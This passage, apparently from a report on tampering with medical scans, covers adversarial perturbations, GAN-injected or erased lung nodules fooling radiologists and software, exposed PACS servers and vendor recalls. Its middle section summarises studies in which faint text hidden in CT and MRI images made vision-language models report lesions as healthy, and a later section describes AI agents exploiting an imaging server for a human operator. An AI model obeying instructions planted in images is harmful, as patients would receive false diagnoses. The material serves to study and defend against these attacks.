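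Software can also look for the perturbation itself. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (2023), detectors of altered lung CT, mammograms and MRI became more accurate as ε increased, while the diagnostic model became less accurate. A stronger change is therefore more likely to cause an error but easier to detect. In the CT experiment by Balli and colleagues, average brightness hardly changed, so it is a poor indicator of tampering, but one measure of fine texture shifted by about 35% when the one-step attack changed a rating and by about 20% when the slower attack did.

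### Hidden instructions in images

Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in words. Developers propose them for drafting radiology reports, among other uses. These models can read writing inside an image, and may treat it as an instruction or as evidence. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, it needs no calculation.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four models on single images from 18 cancer patients, including CT and MRI slices. They added instructions to describe the organ as healthy, either in the accompanying text or in an image, where some of the writing was too faint or small for a person to notice easily. The models missed 17% to 41% of the lesions without these instructions and 57% to 92% with them. Adding a second copy of the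 model as a supervisor did not solve the problem. Telling the model to behave ethically helped only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing the share of successful attacks from 65% to 28%.

Those models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the weakness persists. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, tested ten models on whether 600 brain MRI studies contained a tumour. Adding text that people could not perceive cut median accuracy from 0.69 to 0.43, and the typical model then reported a tumour in 84% of the healthy brains. Protective instructions raised accuracy only to 0.56, and three models still classified every healthy brain as diseased. None of the ten had been validated for clinical diagnosis, and their accuracy on clean images was too low for that use.

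Ordinary perturbations work on these models too. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) builds them using substitute models and leaves the diseased area unchanged, so a check limited to the lesion would miss them. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered scan as normal. The attack was scored from 0 to 1 by combining how misleading the answers were, as rated by another language model, with how little the images had changed, as measured by separate software. It scored 0.67 against InternVL, a general-purpose model, and 0.34 against MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason in steps.

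Asking a model to reason step by step is not a dependable defence against false text in an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put false text on ten surgical videos that showed bleeding. Asking for reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 42% to 67% and lowered another's from 50% to 37%. Hospitals can do more by removing any writing from the image before the model reads it, checking where the file came from, and having a person confirm the answer.

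### How the two kinds of alteration compare

| | Generated or erased lesion | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it misleads | Radiologists, and often diagnostic software as well | Diagnostic software |
| What the attacker must know | What disease looks like in that organ, which a generative model learns from examples | The target model, a good substitute, or how the target answers many trial images |
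| Resampling or lossy compression | Should survive whatever a real lesion survives | May weaken, but not reliably |
| Radiologist's own reading | Often fails to catch it | Should catch the software's error |

The third row is based partly on reasoning. A generated nodule is a visible structure several millimetres across, and compression strong enough to erase it would erase real nodules too. For perturbations, the closest test of resampling is the rescaling and blurring in the ultrasound study, and the closest test of compression is by Ghosh and colleagues, who tried added noise and ComDefend, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. With these defences, the score for misleading answers dropped from 0.75 to about 0.51 on one model and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on another. Neither study used CT volumes compressed as they would be in a hospital archive. Lossless compression restores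 every voxel exactly, so it has no effect on either kind of alteration.

A radiologist's reading is the strongest protection against perturbations, because the true anatomy is still visible. It works best if the radiologist examines the whole scan before looking at the software's result. It protects less when the software decides which scans a radiologist reads first, and not at all when nobody checks the software's result.

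## Whether radiologists and diagnostic software notice

Mirsky and colleagues tested how three radiologists, with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience, read scans in which lesions had been added or removed.

In a blind trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 complete lung CTs without knowing that the study was about tampering. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans in an open trial. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan and had to report only nodules more than 3 millimetres across.

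### Eighty scans without a warning

CT-GAN had altered 60 of the 80 scans, adding nodules to the scans of 30 healthy patients and removing every nodule from the scans of 30 patients with cancer. The other 20 were authentic, half with cancer and half without. Patients counted as having cancer if experts had marked at least one nodule 10 to 16 millimetres wide in their scans in the public collection, so a biopsy had not necessarily confirmed the diagnosis. The added nodules were 14.4 millimetres wide on average.

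The table counts patients. The last row is for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, which read the same scans.

| Reader | Injection: diagnosed cancer | Removal: missed the cancer | Authentic, with cancer: found it | Authentic, no cancer: cleared the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years | 29 of 30 (97%) | 28 of 30 (93%) | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 30 of 30 (100%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
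| Radiologist, 7 years | 30 of 30 (100%) | 26 of 30 (87%) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Diagnostic software | 30 of 30 (100%) | 26 of 30 (87%) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The radiologists were right about the authentic scans in 59 of 60 readings, so carelessness does not explain their errors on the tampered ones. When nodules are counted individually, the radiologists overlooked 9% to 17% of the real nodules in authentic scans, but failed to report 93% to 97% of the nodules that had been removed from altered scans. They also judged the injected nodules to be serious and recommended follow-up for all of those patients.

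The attack's few failures had little to do with suspicion. In one case a radiologist overlooked an injected nodule. In another, a removal left so much noise that it looked like a hazy kind of cancer, which the radiologist diagnosed instead. After a total of 180 readings of tampered scans, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed abnormal, and only the radiologist with five years' experience mentioned something, which was noise near one of the removals. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the cause was inattentional blindness, in which people concentrating on finding one thing overlook something else that is obvious. An experiment published in 2013 had found the effect in radiologists.

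Three readers is a small number, though Mirsky and colleagues say that this is common in medical research and that their readers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They conclude that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results. That is plausible for radiologists with similar experience, but the trial included nobody with 20 years in chest imaging. By comparison, LUNA25's *Reader Study*, part of a 2025 project on judging lung nodules, had 75 readers and 300 cases. The number of scans also limits precision, since even a score of 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 88%.

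All the scans came from the same public collection as CT-GAN's training examples, so the trial does not show how often the alterations would go unnoticed in images from a particular hospital's scanners.

### Which percentages to quote

Mirsky and colleagues report two sets of figures, and later writers quote both. In the introduction, they report that injection misled the radiologists in 99% of cases and removal in 94%, and that these rates fell to 60% and 87% after the warning. In the results section, they report 99.2% and 95.8%, falling to 70% and 90%.

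The second set of figures matches exactly if the software is counted as a fourth reader that misjudged every tampered scan. For injections after the warning, the average is (3 × 60 + 100) / 4 = 70. The same calculation, using the radiologists' unrounded rates, gives the other three figures.

| | Three radiologists | With the software as a fourth reader | Patient counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, blind | 99% | 99.2% | 89 of 90 readings |
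| Removal, blind | 94% | 95.8% | 81 of 90 readings (90%) |
| Injection, after the warning | 60% | 70% | 9 of 15 readings |
| Removal, after the warning | 87% | 90% | 13 of 15 readings |

The patient counts in the last two rows are inferred from the percentages, since five scans and three readers make 15 readings.

The exception is the published 94% for blind removal, which doesn't match the detailed results. They show 81 of 90 readings, or 90%, and counting single nodules instead gives about 95%. They also show that the software caught four of the 30 removals, although the accompanying text describes it as completely fooled. For radiologists in the blind trial, the safest figures to quote are 99% for injection and 90% for removal.

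Whether the software's results are counted with the radiologists' matters most after the warning about tampering. Software cannot take a warning into account, so including it makes the warning look less useful than it was. Among the radiologists alone, the success rate of injections fell from 99% to 60% after the warning, while that of removals hardly changed.

### Twenty scans after a warning

The open trial had five scans of each kind, so half had been tampered with. The radiologists had to identify real nodules, fake nodules, and places where a nodule had been removed. Their average accuracy was 61% for injections and 39% for removals.

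Accuracy fell below 50%, the level expected from guessing, mostly because the radiologists rarely reported a removal. Across the three readers, the results list 30 removed nodules and 23 places where nothing had been removed. The radiologists recognised only 2 of the 30 removals and raised false alarms at 5 of the 23 other places. The radiologist with five years' experience made both correct identifications. A successful removal is hard to spot because it leaves ordinary-looking lung, whereas a fake nodule gives the reader something to examine.

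The same radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of the injections. Mirsky and colleagues infer from this that training could help, though perhaps only against a known generator. The radiologists had little confidence in their answers, and the researchers expect that someone so likely to be wrong would often choose not to report a suspicion.

The same radiologist caught all ten pasted nodules in the splicing experiment but also raised three false alarms. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with CT-GAN, which they describe as succeeding nearly every time, but that rate comes from radiologists who had no warning, whereas this one knew that some nodules were fake. The open trial is a fairer comparison, and injections still misled the radiologists in 60% of readings there. CT-GAN remains clearly better, though by a smaller margin. Nobody tried the pasted nodules on an unwarned radiologist,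 who might have missed some of them.

### Diagnostic software reads the altered image

The diagnostic program in the CT-GAN trials did no better than the radiologists, although it had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a competition for lung cancer diagnosis. If a hospital used such a program to check a radiologist's reading of a tampered scan, the program would usually make the same mistake.

Zingarini and colleagues tested the same prize-winning system, by Fangzhou Liao and colleagues, on the altered scans in M3Dsynth. They skipped the network that finds nodules and applied only the one that scores how likely a nodule is to be malignant, directly at the altered spot. Before the alterations, malignant nodules generally scored higher than benign ones, with some overlap. Afterwards, spots where the generators had shrunk or removed a nodule scored as benign nodules had before, and spots where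 they had injected or enlarged one scored as malignant nodules had.

Zingarini and colleagues published the result as a pair of histograms, without an error rate. They did not run the first network, so the test does not show how often the complete system would have found an injected nodule on its own. They also point out that a real diagnosis depends on all the nodules in a scan. The swap is still strong evidence that the new tissue has the features this classifier responds to. In a narrow sense the classifier worked correctly, because it scored the tissue in the file, and its developers had not built it to check where the tissue came from.

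The problem extends beyond lung CT. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues used a GAN to alter mammograms and tested the images on a program that detects breast cancer. More than two-thirds of the altered images fooled it, according to *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

Both lung studies used a system from 2017, and nodule software has improved since. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT*, 16 radiologists each read 340 scans with and without a newer program. Their sensitivity was 24.3% higher with the program, with no meaningful rise in false positives. But a program that finds more real nodules will probably also find more of the convincing fakes and draw the radiologist's attention to them, so this improvement does not make it a better defence against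 injection. The newer program might do better with a careless removal that leaves part of a nodule behind, but neither lung study tested that.

### Wholly synthetic X-rays

Much larger groups of radiologists have since taken part in tests of synthetic images. In the best-known study, *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, published in *Radiology* in March 2026, Tordjman and colleagues showed 264 X-rays to 17 radiologists from six countries. Half of the images were real and half were AI-generated from scratch. The study therefore tested flat, wholly synthetic images, not tampered scans.

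In the first phase, the radiologists did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and gave diagnoses. GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had made 77 of the X-rays. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% of the radiologists reported AI-generated images.

The 41% is the share of radiologists, seven of 17 according to Tordjman and colleagues' abstract, and not the share of fake X-rays that those seven recognised. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, is unclear on whether the figure refers to radiologists or images. The other ten radiologists worked through 77 fakes without reporting that any were present, perhaps partly because they did not know such images were possible. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of the participants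 had been unaware that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

In the second phase, the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic and tried to identify them. Their average accuracy was 75% (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%), and individual scores ranged from about 58% to 92%. The third phase used 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a diffusion model built to generate chest X-rays. Accuracy was 70%, too close to the second phase's 75% to establish a difference.

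Many of the clues were anatomical, such as overly smooth bones, overly straight spines and overly symmetrical lungs. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) lists overly smooth bones with an even outer layer as the most common sign, in 47% of cases, followed by uniform grain in 35%. Radiologists who specialise in bones and joints did better than their colleagues, which is consistent with many of the clues being in the bones. A radiologist who has learned these signs would find few of them in a tampered CT, because almost all of the scan is authentic.

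Four general-purpose AI models did the same sorting. On images made by GPT-4o, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time and GPT-5 83%, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both below 60%. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to about 76% on images from RoentGen. These models are now outdated, but the drop suggests that a model's accuracy on a familiar generator's images poorly predicts its accuracy on another's.

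### Fakes built from a real image are harder to spot

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to tampering. The researchers used two newer models, from OpenAI and Google, to make chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. The models made half of the fakes from a written description alone and the other half from a description and a healthy person's X-ray. Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience judged 1,280 fakes and 320 real images one at a time.

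They recognised 45% of the fakes and wrongly called 7.6% of the real images fake. Starting from a real X-ray made a large difference:

| Model | Fakes recognised, made from text alone | Fakes recognised, built from a real X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Both together | 56.1% | 34.0% |

The models still redrew the entire image, so this is not a test of local tampering. But the pattern, that fakes are harder to spot when they use more of a real patient's image, fits the CT-GAN results. The radiologists in the *Radiology* study missed only about one fake in five, according to Hall. Newer generators may explain part of the difference, though the two studies also had different readers, body parts and proportions of fakes.

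The study with the most readers, by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams, was published in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, 182 radiologists looked at 20 synthetic and 10 real images. They correctly identified 75% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones. They recognised 70% of the synthetic CT images and 91% of the synthetic X-rays, but that difference could be chance, because the 20 synthetic images were spread over several types of scan. A single convincing image can also lower an average, and only 24% of the radiologists gave the right answer on one of the head CTs.

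Results vary more in tests on tumours in full CT volumes. In *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024), four radiologists each examined 240 volumes per organ for three organs, half with real tumours and half with synthetic ones. All four judged more than 90% of the real tumours to be real, but two recognised fewer than 40% of the synthetic ones in every organ. Results also differ by organ. In the test by Wu and colleagues, radiologists recognised only 30.8% of synthetic pancreatic tumours, and their overall accuracy was highest for lung tumours, at 65.8%.

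Some generators often fail to fool clinicians. In the 2022 study *Generation of synthetic ground glass nodules using generative adversarial networks (GANs)*, four clinicians judged 51 synthetic nodules of a hazy type called ground glass and classified only 19 as real. The unconvincing ones had flat grey values or unnatural outlines, some of them rectangular. A success rate from one generator, organ or type of nodule may not apply to another.

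### Experience and second opinions

There is only weak evidence that senior radiologists catch what junior ones miss. Neither Tordjman and colleagues nor Cronshaw and Williams found a link between years of experience and accuracy, though the junior radiologists in Wu and colleagues' test did somewhat worse than the rest, recognising 41.5% of the synthetic tumours. Specialist knowledge seems to help a little. In Cronshaw and Williams's study, radiologists with a relevant speciality classified 80.7% of images correctly, compared with 76.9% for the others.

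A second reading is also a weak safeguard. In the CT-GAN trials the radiologists agreed strongly about the diagnosis, so another radiologist would most likely have confirmed the wrong one. Radiologists agree little more than chance would predict about whether a lesion is real. Fleiss' kappa was 0.18 for the four radiologists who judged pancreatic tumours for Shi and colleagues, and 0.13 for the X-rays that Wang and colleagues' models had built from real ones. If one reader suspects a fake, the next will often disagree, and the hospital has no easy way to tell which of them is right. Voting does not solve this, because for 28 of the 45 synthetic tumours in Wu and colleagues' study, more than half of the 13 radiologists accepted the tumour as real.

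### Rare tampering and earlier scans

In most of these tests, at least half of the images were tampered or synthetic. In the blind CT-GAN trial, three-quarters were. The radiologists in that trial were not looking for fakes, so the proportion probably mattered less. However, half of the 80 scans appeared to show a large nodule, which may have made the radiologists more inclined to report one.

When radiologists know that some images are fake, the proportion of fakes matters a great deal. If one image in 10,000 were fake and radiologists performed as they did in Wang and colleagues' study, then in every 10,000 images they would wrongly suspect about 760 authentic ones and would still miss the fake more often than not. Radiologists would soon stop raising such suspicions. The open-trial results therefore probably overstate what a general warning to staff would achieve, though a specific warning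 about one patient's scan might do better.

The tests also left out the patient's earlier scans, which radiologists normally consult when they exist. Wang and colleagues found that readers who had missed a fake did better when they saw it next to a real X-ray showing the same disease. That X-ray came from another person, so the result is only indirect evidence that a patient's own earlier scans would help. Earlier scans would probably help more against removal than against injection, because a new 14-millimetre nodule in a lung that was clear a year ago is medically believable, while a known nodule of that size that vanishes without treatment needs an explanation. Some nodules caused by infection do clear up, however. A patient having a first scan has no earlier one to compare.

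## Where scans can be altered in storage and on the network

Radiologists and diagnostic software usually miss a well-made alteration, so a hospital has to protect every machine and connection that a scan passes through before the radiologist opens it.

Mirsky and colleagues mapped these machines for a typical hospital, using technical literature, commercial products and their own surveys of hospitals. They assume an attacker who may work at the hospital or be willing to enter the building. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more limited attacker, who has no stolen password or existing access to the hospital and can use only the parts of a server that are open to anyone on the internet.

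### Points of access

| Point | Scans exposed | State of the scans | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner workstation | Every new scan from that scanner | At rest until sent, and in memory | Control of the workstation, through a login, a software flaw or physical access |
| Link from scanner to PACS | Every scan that crosses it | In transit | A position on that part of the network, and traffic without effective protection |
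| PACS server | Every stored scan, old or new | At rest | An administrator's or service login, a software flaw, or a server that accepts strangers |
| Radiology information system (RIS) | Potentially every scan, by way of the PACS | At rest on the PACS server | A login with rights over the PACS, or a flaw in the RIS software |
| Viewer or radiologist's computer | Scans opened or saved there | In memory, or at rest if saved | Control of the computer or of the viewing software |
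| Web portal | Scans the portal can retrieve | At rest behind the portal, in transit to the browser | A login, or a flaw in the portal |
| Disc brought by a patient | Scans on that disc | At rest | Possession of the disc before the hospital copies it |

The RIS is an indirect route to the images, because they are stored on the PACS server. Mirsky and colleagues still count it among the points that can expose every scan, along with the server and the link from the scanner. They also cite a researcher at the security company McAfee who showed that an attacker could use a web portal to change a patient's 3D scan.

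Where a scan is altered also determines which copies remain unaltered. If malicious software alters a scan only in the viewer's memory, the archive still holds the original, and a doctor who opens it on another computer will see the true anatomy. If the scan is altered on the scanner workstation before it is sent, every later copy contains the change, including the backups. An attacker who controls the PACS server can also change old scans, including those radiologists use for comparison.

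Several computers outside the imaging department can also reach the PACS. An administrative assistant who manages the scanners' schedules may have a PC with access to both email and the PACS. Other departments open images from their own workstations, the staff Wi-Fi is often on the same internal network, and a partner clinic may have a permanent connection. The PACS is therefore usually connected to the internet indirectly, even if it has no direct link. A hospital that lists only its imaging equipment will miss these routes.

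### Outsiders, insiders and patients

An outsider may gain access through an internet-facing server or portal, through a partner's network, or by tricking an employee into giving up a password. They may also visit in person under a false pretext. If the PACS has no direct internet connection, a remote attacker has to get into the hospital's general network first and reach the PACS from there, which gives the hospital a second chance to stop them.

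Insiders already have some of the access needed to alter scans. A technician handles new scans, a PACS administrator can reach the whole archive, and a manufacturer's service engineer may have a login that works at many hospitals. Passwords and encryption do little to stop people who use their own accounts, so the hospital depends more on limiting what each account can change and recording who changed what. Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to internal threats, but that figure covers attacks of every kind and is weak evidence of how often an insider would alter a scan.

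Patients who alter their own scans, for instance to support an insurance claim, may not need to break into any hospital system. They can lawfully obtain a copy, change it at home and take the disc to another hospital. Encrypting the second hospital's network doesn't prevent this, because the hospital accepts the altered scan through an ordinary procedure. Staff can avoid the problem by requesting the scan directly from the hospital that made it. A patient who wants to change the original record has to break in like any other outsider, and Mirsky and colleagues expect a small clinic to be a much easier target than a hospital. Some small clinics connect their imaging systems directly to the internet.

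Discs and USB drives can also carry malicious software. In Keen (2026), *Radiology vs. ransomware*, the neuroradiologist Reza Forghani warns hospitals never to load the contents without a rigorous review. A virus scan is only part of such a review, because it cannot show whether the images are authentic.

### The hospital test of 2019

Mirsky and colleagues tested the link between a CT scanner and the PACS in a working hospital, with the hospital's permission. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images as they crossed the internal network.

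The workstation sent one copy of the scan unencrypted to an internal web viewing service and another to the PACS storage server over TLS 1.2. TLS normally encrypts a connection, but the contents of the second copy were readable too. Within ten minutes the team had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff, because some of the hospital's systems sent login details unencrypted to many machines at once.

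Those passwords may have been a bigger problem than the readable scan, because a doctor's login may give access to years of stored images from any computer on the network. Someone intercepting traffic on one network link sees only the scans sent over it.

The paper does not explain why the TLS connection was readable. TLS 1.2 allows settings that check messages for changes but leave them unencrypted. If the hospital's equipment used one of these, an eavesdropper could have read the copy sent over TLS but not altered it unnoticed. The copy sent to the web viewer had no such protection. The paper's abstract reports that the team both intercepted and manipulated scans, but the account of the test gives details only of the interception. A hospital cannot rely on TLS being selected in a menu and has to inspect the network traffic itself.

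The researchers told the hospital's IT staff and its PACS supplier about the problems. They also learned that hospitals did not commonly encrypt internal PACS traffic. Old scanners, portals and databases often could not support encryption, and some people believed that a PACS without a direct internet connection did not need it. But the test shows that an attacker inside the building can read the traffic without using the internet.

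The 2019 finding comes from one hospital, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is now, but imaging software still makes it easy to set up a system with the same weakness. In 2026, Yaben and colleagues installed four PACS servers and two viewers from five suppliers. Most started an unencrypted DICOM service by default. None required a login for DICOM connections or encrypted scans in storage or in transit. Two also had administration pages protected only by a default password. The researchers had turned off the Windows firewall for these tests. In a normal installation, it would block some outside connections unless someone changed its settings.

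### Servers that anyone on the internet can reach

Researchers can count exposed imaging servers by sending a DICOM greeting to addresses across the internet and recording which ones reply, or by searching a service such as Shodan that does this continuously. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers with a quick Shodan search. *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* (Yazdanmehr, 2023) reported 3,806 DICOM servers. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* (Huq and Alves) used Shodan data from November and December 2025, and Yaben and colleagues ran their own scan in January 2026.

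Some of the systems that reply are honeypots, fake servers that security researchers set up to attract and record attackers, and these inflate the totals.

| Count | When | Servers | How the count dealt with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues | 2019 | 1,849 DICOM, 842 PACS | No filtering described |
| Yazdanmehr | 2023 | 3,806 | Filtered, by an undisclosed method |
| Huq and Alves | Late 2025 | 3,627 | Checked the replies and Shodan's own decoy score |
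| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026 | 3,979 | Removed 2,625 of 6,646 apparent servers |

The methods differ too much for these numbers to show a trend. About a third of the servers that Huq and Alves counted did not identify their software. Yaben and colleagues treated a missing identifier as a sign of a decoy server (honeypot) and excluded 1,194 addresses for that reason. Applying the same rule to the late 2025 count would cut it to about 2,450. The rule may be too strict, since Yaben and colleagues acknowledge that the honeypot software they studied may not be the only software that omits the identifier.

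In late 2025, Huq and Alves found 321 servers running a 2009 version of the OsiriX viewer. Yaben and colleagues later learned of 147 honeypots that imitate OsiriX, so some of the 321 servers may be decoys.

After Yaben and colleagues removed the likely decoys, 4,021 addresses remained. Only 42 of them refused a connection, while the other 3,979 accepted an unencrypted connection and a harmless test command without requiring a login. Among the servers that accepted, 1,782 ran outdated or discontinued software, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. The scan covered five common DICOM ports and left out web portals, so the true number of exposed systems is probably higher.

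An open connection of this kind threatens the integrity of scans as well as patients' privacy. DICOM has commands for storing, finding and retrieving files, and the standard does not require servers to restrict any of them to known users. In all six products that Yaben and colleagues installed, any client that could connect could use all the commands. For ethical reasons, they did not try the commands on the servers they found online, so they cannot say how many would have accepted a false image or how many held real patients' scans. Yaben and colleagues report that Yazdanmehr did retrieve records in the 2023 study and found more than 16 million accessible without a login, which they argue makes it implausible that most exposed servers hold only test data.

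Large hospitals do not seem to account for most of the exposure. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, although ownership records are incomplete. Yazdanmehr found that more than 73% of the servers were in the cloud or on DSL, an ordinary broadband connection, and blamed small facilities' lack of expertise. In the late 2025 count, 31% were in the cloud. A cloud provider may have excellent security, but the customer decides who can connect, and one wrong setting can open a server to everyone.

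Of the 3,627 servers Huq and Alves found worldwide, a third were in the United States, 12% in India and 7% in Brazil. They counted 75 in the United Kingdom, where Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 systems answering on the most common DICOM port alone. Only five of the 3,627 servers used the port set aside for DICOM over TLS, though some may encrypt traffic on other ports.

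Warnings have had little effect. Yaben and colleagues checked the same servers in April 2026, then contacted suppliers and their regional cyber emergency team, and checked again in May. About half had gone offline by April. The researchers think most of these were temporary installations or had changed addresses. Only 87 of those still online showed signs of an update. After the warnings, fewer than 5% of the changes they observed made a server meaningfully safer. Many suppliers were sceptical or blamed their customers, and one classified the report as spam.

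### Flaws in imaging software

Even a hospital with nothing exposed to the internet depends on the security of its imaging software, and recent recalls involve several of the points in the inventory. The FDA divides recalls into three classes by the risk to patients, and the recalls of IntelePACS, Centricity Universal Viewer and Revolution Apex described below are in Class II, the middle one. In a software recall, the manufacturer issues a fix or a temporary precaution, and the hospital usually keeps using the product.

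The case closest to image tampering is a flaw in Intelerad's PACS software, IntelePACS, described in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 9 November 2026). The flaw lets an attacker take over an administrator's session. The attacker could then change or delete study data and lock out legitimate users. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access tightly while it developed patches, and Yesil advises them to review administrators' rights immediately as well.

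GE HealthCare has reported flaws in three other parts of the chain since the start of 2026:

- **Radiology information system:** GE HealthCare's *Cybersecurity vulnerability affecting Centricity RIS-i configured with Instant Messenger* (2026) warns that an attacker without a login could run their own code through the messaging component and might be able to manipulate data.
- **Viewer:** Some versions of Centricity Universal Viewer could expose users' logins on the workstation, as Iversen (2026), in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*, reports. The FDA notice lists data manipulation among the possible results.
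- **Scanner:** A recall that began in March covers 24 Revolution Apex CT systems in the United States. The flaw is in how a connected server checks users' identities, according to Iversen (2026), in *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*.

An earlier GE recall covered several Centricity products, including a PACS, whose service logins an attacker could identify. According to the FDA notice, someone with these logins could enter the system and potentially alter patient data. Changing doctors' passwords would not prevent this, because the service logins are separate.

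These notices describe what an attacker could do and do not establish that anyone has done it. "Data" in a notice may mean the image, the patient's name or the examination date, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer which of these an attacker could change. Several notices from GE do not prove that its products are less secure than others, since a company that looks for flaws and reports them will appear in recall databases more often than one that does not.

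Scanners can remain vulnerable for a long time because they rarely receive software updates. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security reported flaws in Philips Brilliance CT scanners that took little skill to exploit, including fixed passwords built into the software. Mirsky and colleagues expected other systems to have many similar weaknesses.

Attackers have also disguised malicious software as DICOM viewers. In February 2025 the security company Forescout reported fake Philips viewers that installed a backdoor for remote control, a program that records keystrokes and another that mines cryptocurrency. Forescout thought the victims were more likely to be patients who wanted to look at their own scans. Hospitals are also at risk when a patient brings in an infected device or a doctor installs a free viewer at home. The programs could steal passwords, but Forescout did not report that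 they altered any images.

### Exposure, theft and proven alteration

An exposed server is one that a stranger can reach. There is much less evidence that anyone has stolen data from such servers than that the servers are exposed, and much less still that anyone has altered a scan.

Yaben and colleagues ran two decoy servers, each holding fake patient records, for 324 days to find out what strangers do with an exposed server. After they removed irrelevant traffic, 4,998 of the 23,405 logged sessions remained. Visitors sent 212 test commands and made 15 searches that requested every patient's record, but nobody downloaded an image. Twelve of the searches came from an academic institution that describes its network scans as harmless, and the other three came from two other sources.

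This is evidence of interest in patient records, but weak evidence about tampering. The decoy software imitates only part of DICOM, and Shodan had publicly labelled both machines as honeypots, so a careful attacker would have had good reason to leave.

A more serious intrusion occurred in September 2026. *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes Amazon's reconstruction of a 48-hour campaign against university networks in East Asia. A suspected China-linked operator gave AI agents a list of addresses and told them to gain control. On one target, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source AI application for medical images, and exploited it within about 11 minutes. They later gained full control of the server, and the operator directed them to a second university running the same software.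 On 23 November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws under active attack.

The operator chose the targets but did not have to find the flaw or plan each step, so hospitals can no longer assume that specialised imaging software is too obscure for attackers to study. They should include research and AI servers in the inventory, since these often hold copies of scans and may connect to the PACS. Amazon's account shows that the agents could write files to the server, but The Hacker News does not report that they changed any medical images.

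Cyberattacks on healthcare are common. Keen cites at least 289 incidents at EU healthcare providers in 2024, and 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US healthcare in 2025. But Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of an imaging informatics society, told Keen that no published data exists on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. He also said that such attacks had grown exponentially since 2000, which is hard to check without the data.

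None of these studies, recalls and incident reports documents an attacker altering a real patient's scan to change a diagnosis. Researchers made the alterations that have been demonstrated. Tampering is therefore much less well established as a real-world crime than theft or ransomware, though a successful case could easily go unrecorded because the resulting diagnosis would look ordinary.

To prove that a scan was altered, a hospital generally needs a copy from before the change. If the attacker has not reached the scanner, its copy would often be the best one. But James Whitfill, an executive at a US hospital group, told Keen that most scanners automatically delete images when their storage fills up. The original may be gone if the hospital waits weeks to investigate.

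## What harm could follow, and how likely it is

No attack on a real patient has been documented, so the best guide to the harm is how doctors ordinarily respond to a suspicious nodule or a clear scan. Lung cancer is the natural example because researchers have tested tampering most thoroughly on lung scans, and large studies show what happens to patients after a nodule is found.

### A false nodule in a healthy person

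Suppose a healthy 60-year-old has a chest CT after a fall, and someone adds a 14-millimetre nodule before the radiologist opens the scan. Mirsky and colleagues call the attack untargeted if the attacker does not care who the patient is. An attacker who wants to harm a particular person has to wait for that person to need a scan, or cause one, for example by making a false appointment. The hospital could detect a false appointment early by asking the doctor named on the order whether they requested the scan.

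A radiologist will probably report an injected nodule as suspicious. In the blind CT-GAN trial, the radiologists agreed that about a third of the injected cancers needed immediate surgery or biopsy and that all needed follow-up. They thought nearly all of the patients would be at risk without treatment. More experienced radiologists rated the cancers as more malignant.

Earlier scans can make the false diagnosis more convincing, because a false nodule would appear to be new or growing. *Management and Outcomes of Pulmonary Nodules in a Real-World Setting* describes patients referred to a university hospital for tissue sampling between 2022 and 2024. Nearly 70% arrived with a series of CT scans, and in 80% of those cases the nodule was new or growing. Blood tests and symptoms are also unlikely to expose the error, since no routine blood test can rule out early lung cancer and many people who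 have it feel well.

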